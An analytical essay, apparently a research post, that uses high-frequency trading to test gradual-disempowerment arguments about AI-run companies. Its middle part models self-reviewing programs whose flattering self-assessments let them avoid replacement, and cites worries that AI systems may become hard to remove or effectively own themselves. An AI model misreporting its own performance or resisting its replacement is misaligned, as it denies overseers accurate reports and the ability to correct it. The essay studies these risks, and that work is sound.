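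Most of a trading firm's opponents are algorithms, so a firm that waits for a person to approve an order usually loses the trade. A retailer's customers are mostly people, who take minutes or days to decide and can shop elsewhere if they are unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP, and while people do most of the buying, a company that serves them badly loses money. If AI agents did the shopping and negotiated with suppliers, as companies' software does in Critch's stories, the retailer's position would be much closer to a trading firm's.

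A freight carrier that bids a dollar less than its rivals can win a whole truckload, much as the fastest trading firm can win the race for a stale quote. But a carrier with 100 trucks can carry only 100 loads at a time, so its rivals get the rest. A carrier or retailer also tends to win by charging less or delivering sooner, which customers value. Competition for rank among such companies could still be wasteful, but customers would benefit more from it than investors do from trading a microsecond faster.

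A trading firm's owners can afford to stop its software. In 2025 a day without trading would have cost Jane Street about $160 million in revenue on average, plus any losses on positions it couldn't adjust. Investors could have traded with someone else. A supermarket chain that stopped for a day would waste fresh food and leave some customers with nowhere to shop, so its owners might leave a system running even if they no longer trusted it.

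The writers on AI risk fear something close to this. Hendrycks expects AI systems that are hard to remove to outlast those that are easy to remove, and Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some could effectively own themselves. Trading firms offer little evidence either way, because they are unusually easy to stop and their owners are often on site.

**Regulation.** Kulveit and colleagues contrast human labor, which comes with taxes and safety rules, with AI systems, which they say work in a "regulatory vacuum". In trading, regulators have written rules specifically for automated decisions, and exchanges record every message. This makes it riskier for a firm to give its software weak legal constraints. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $10 million, which it keeps even if a regulator catches it. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a fine of more than $20 million makes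 the offense unprofitable on average. If the chance is 5%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. An AI-run retailer whose decisions nobody records would therefore have more to gain from breaking rules than a trading firm does, even if the fines were the same.

People at a trading firm compare strategies and remove the weak ones, but in a company run by AI, the AI would by definition make those decisions too, including whether to replace itself. This could favor systems that overrate their own work.

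Suppose a company uses 200 programs, and each one reviews its own results every quarter. Half use an accurate measure and have a 20% chance each quarter of recommending their own replacement. The other half happen to use a flattering measure, and their chance is 5%. After two years, about 17 of the accurate programs and 66 of the flattering ones are still running, so flattering programs make up 80% of the survivors, even if no program has survival as a goal. Hendrycks describes this kind of selection, but it can't be seen in trading firms, because people there judge the programs by the money they make.

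An AI-run company as a whole would thus work under very different conditions from a trading firm, but some of its activities might not. Software that changes prices on a shopping site every few seconds in response to rivals' software is competing against other machines, possibly for a single top position, and its results can quickly be measured in money. Trading is a reasonable guide to activities like that.

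### Markets faster than human reactions

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) used evidence from trading to argue that machines behave differently, not just faster, once they are too fast for people to intervene in real time.

The 2012 preprint of that study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, examined US share prices from 2006 to 2011. The researchers found 18,520 cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. There were roughly a dozen cases per trading day across the market, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

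The sizes of the price jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, as price changes do over longer periods. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter jumps, the pattern broke down, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people can still override algorithms and influence prices only over periods longer than about a second.

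They explain the difference with a model in which *N* traders watch the last *m* price movements and choose among 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies. Eight traders can easily all behave differently, but 100 traders average about six to a strategy, so many of them buy or sell together. Doubling the number of traders doubles the size of the price swings in the crowded case, but raises it by at most about 41% in the uncrowded case. The researchers associate very short timescales with crowding, because a program that has to react in milliseconds can use little information.

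The data fit this account but don't establish it. The researchers couldn't see who made the trades, and they said they might need that information to distinguish their explanation from others. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared similar jumps in different years and found that liquidity plays a dominant role. If few orders are waiting, even an ordinary sale can push the price a long way, whether a person or a program sends it.

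The crowding idea may matter more for AI-run organizations than the exact one-second limit. If 50 retailers all buy their pricing software from the same three suppliers, they may react to a shortage in only three ways. That could cause sudden shortages or price swings even at a speed people can follow. In the model, adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies reduces the jumps about tenfold.

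These data cover only prices, so they can't show whether firms that removed people did better than firms that kept them. They also come from trading under one set of market rules. A trading pause like the one in the Flash Crash can give people time to make some decisions that would otherwise be too fast for them.

### Does competition push people out of slower decisions?

A person would lose a race for a stale quote even with perfect judgment, because people react too slowly. That doesn't show that an organization is at a disadvantage if a person takes a day to decide on its budget, so we can't infer from trading that competition will push people out of one kind of decision after another, starting with the fastest.

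Suppose an opportunity loses half its value every *h* hours. Software can act on it immediately, while a person takes *t* hours but improves the result by a fraction *g*. Before counting the person's pay, it is worth waiting for the person if

(1 + *g*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*) > 1.

The table applies this to four decisions. The times are invented, apart from the human reaction time.

| Decision | Time a person takes | Time for the opportunity to lose half its value | Improvement needed |
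|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to hit a stale quote | 0.2 seconds | 50 microseconds | Impossibly large |
| What price to quote on a client's large order | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 3.5% |
| How much capital to give a strategy | 1 day | 60 days | 1.2% |
| Whether to open a shop | 2 weeks | 2 years | 1.3% |

Faster competition shortens the time an opportunity lasts, so firms lose more by waiting. That is why people no longer handle individual orders. Better AI instead reduces how much a person can add. If a person can't improve the AI's decisions, *g* falls to zero and there is no reason to wait for one, even when there is plenty of time to decide. The history of high-frequency trading is good evidence about what firms lose through delay, but little evidence about what happens once people have nothing to add.

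The cost of paying people can also lead firms to automate slow decisions when the stakes are small. If it costs $50 for a person to review a decision, the review has to improve the result by more than 50% to be worthwhile when the decision is worth $100, but by only more than 0.005% when it is worth $1 million. A retailer makes many slow, low-stakes decisions, such as how much of one product to order for one shop, so it could automate most of them long before AI is good enough to run the company.

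Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that people still make slower, larger decisions at trading firms. *A day in the life of an options trader at Citadel Securities* (Toulon, 2026) profiles a trader who quotes prices to clients for very large trades in index options. Before the market opens, she meets colleagues to discuss risk and the desk's performance. Her job isn't typical of high-frequency trading because she serves clients directly. But the firm also trades at high speed, and it could presumably have automated her job if that were more profitable.

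The firms are also still recruiting. eFinancialCareers' *How much experience do staff at electronic trading firms really have?* (2026) examined the records of 3,771 people at seven large firms who were registered with the US brokerage industry's regulator. Over a quarter had worked in finance for less than two years. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in people's skills once they foresee automating the work. These firms understand automation better than most, yet they are still training beginners. Some recruits may only be replacing people who left, so the figure doesn't prove the firms are growing.

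More computing power seems to go with more hiring, at least for now. McMurray reports that having more AI chips usually leads a trading firm to hire more machine-learning staff, as well as engineers to run the data centers. Pay also shows that these firms still depend on people. In 2010 and 2011, GETCO paid its staff about half of what it had left after paying other companies for things like exchange fees and data lines. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of US GDP at around 60%. A firm could apparently automate almost every order and still pay its staff nearly as large a share as the US economy as a whole does.

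Jane Street has moved toward slower decisions as it has grown. According to an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), the firm told its debt investors that its strategies now include long-term bets like a hedge fund's. Outsiders don't know how much software helps choose these positions. But if Jane Street were losing to rivals wherever people were slow, it would have little reason to expand into investments that last for months.

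People could lose these roles as AI improves. Optiver reports in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* that it gave language models its exam for interns, on which the interns' median score was 61%. The models did about as well as the interns in many areas. In a simulation designed for traders with six months' experience, newer models did better than older ones but worse than the firm's own traders.

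The models would correctly update a price after one piece of news and trade on it, then fail to update it again when more news arrived. Sometimes they recognized that another trader knew more than they did but still traded at a price that would lose money on average. They were also too cautious, trading less than they should have or hedging when taking the risk would have been profitable. A trading firm has a reason to train that caution out of them, but it may not learn how much caution is best until it has a month of losses.

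Optiver had published these results by May 2026, so they don't cover the models released since. The firm already uses language models widely for analysis, prototypes and education. Its results are evidence of how much its traders could add at the time, not of a permanent limit on what AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Optiver's tests suggest that people's role in the slower decisions depends heavily on whether that assumption holds.

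Banks and asset managers are considering similar changes. One markets executive quoted in *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight AI agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. The two remaining people would build and supervise the agents. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, and relationships protect traders much less when they trade through an anonymous order book.

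The evidence supports the claim that competition has pushed people out of fast trading decisions, but it doesn't yet show that keeping people in the slow ones makes a firm lose business. Staff numbers can't settle this, because a firm could hire more people while giving them less authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. A regulator could ask trading firms for both figures and compare them with how fast each firm grows.
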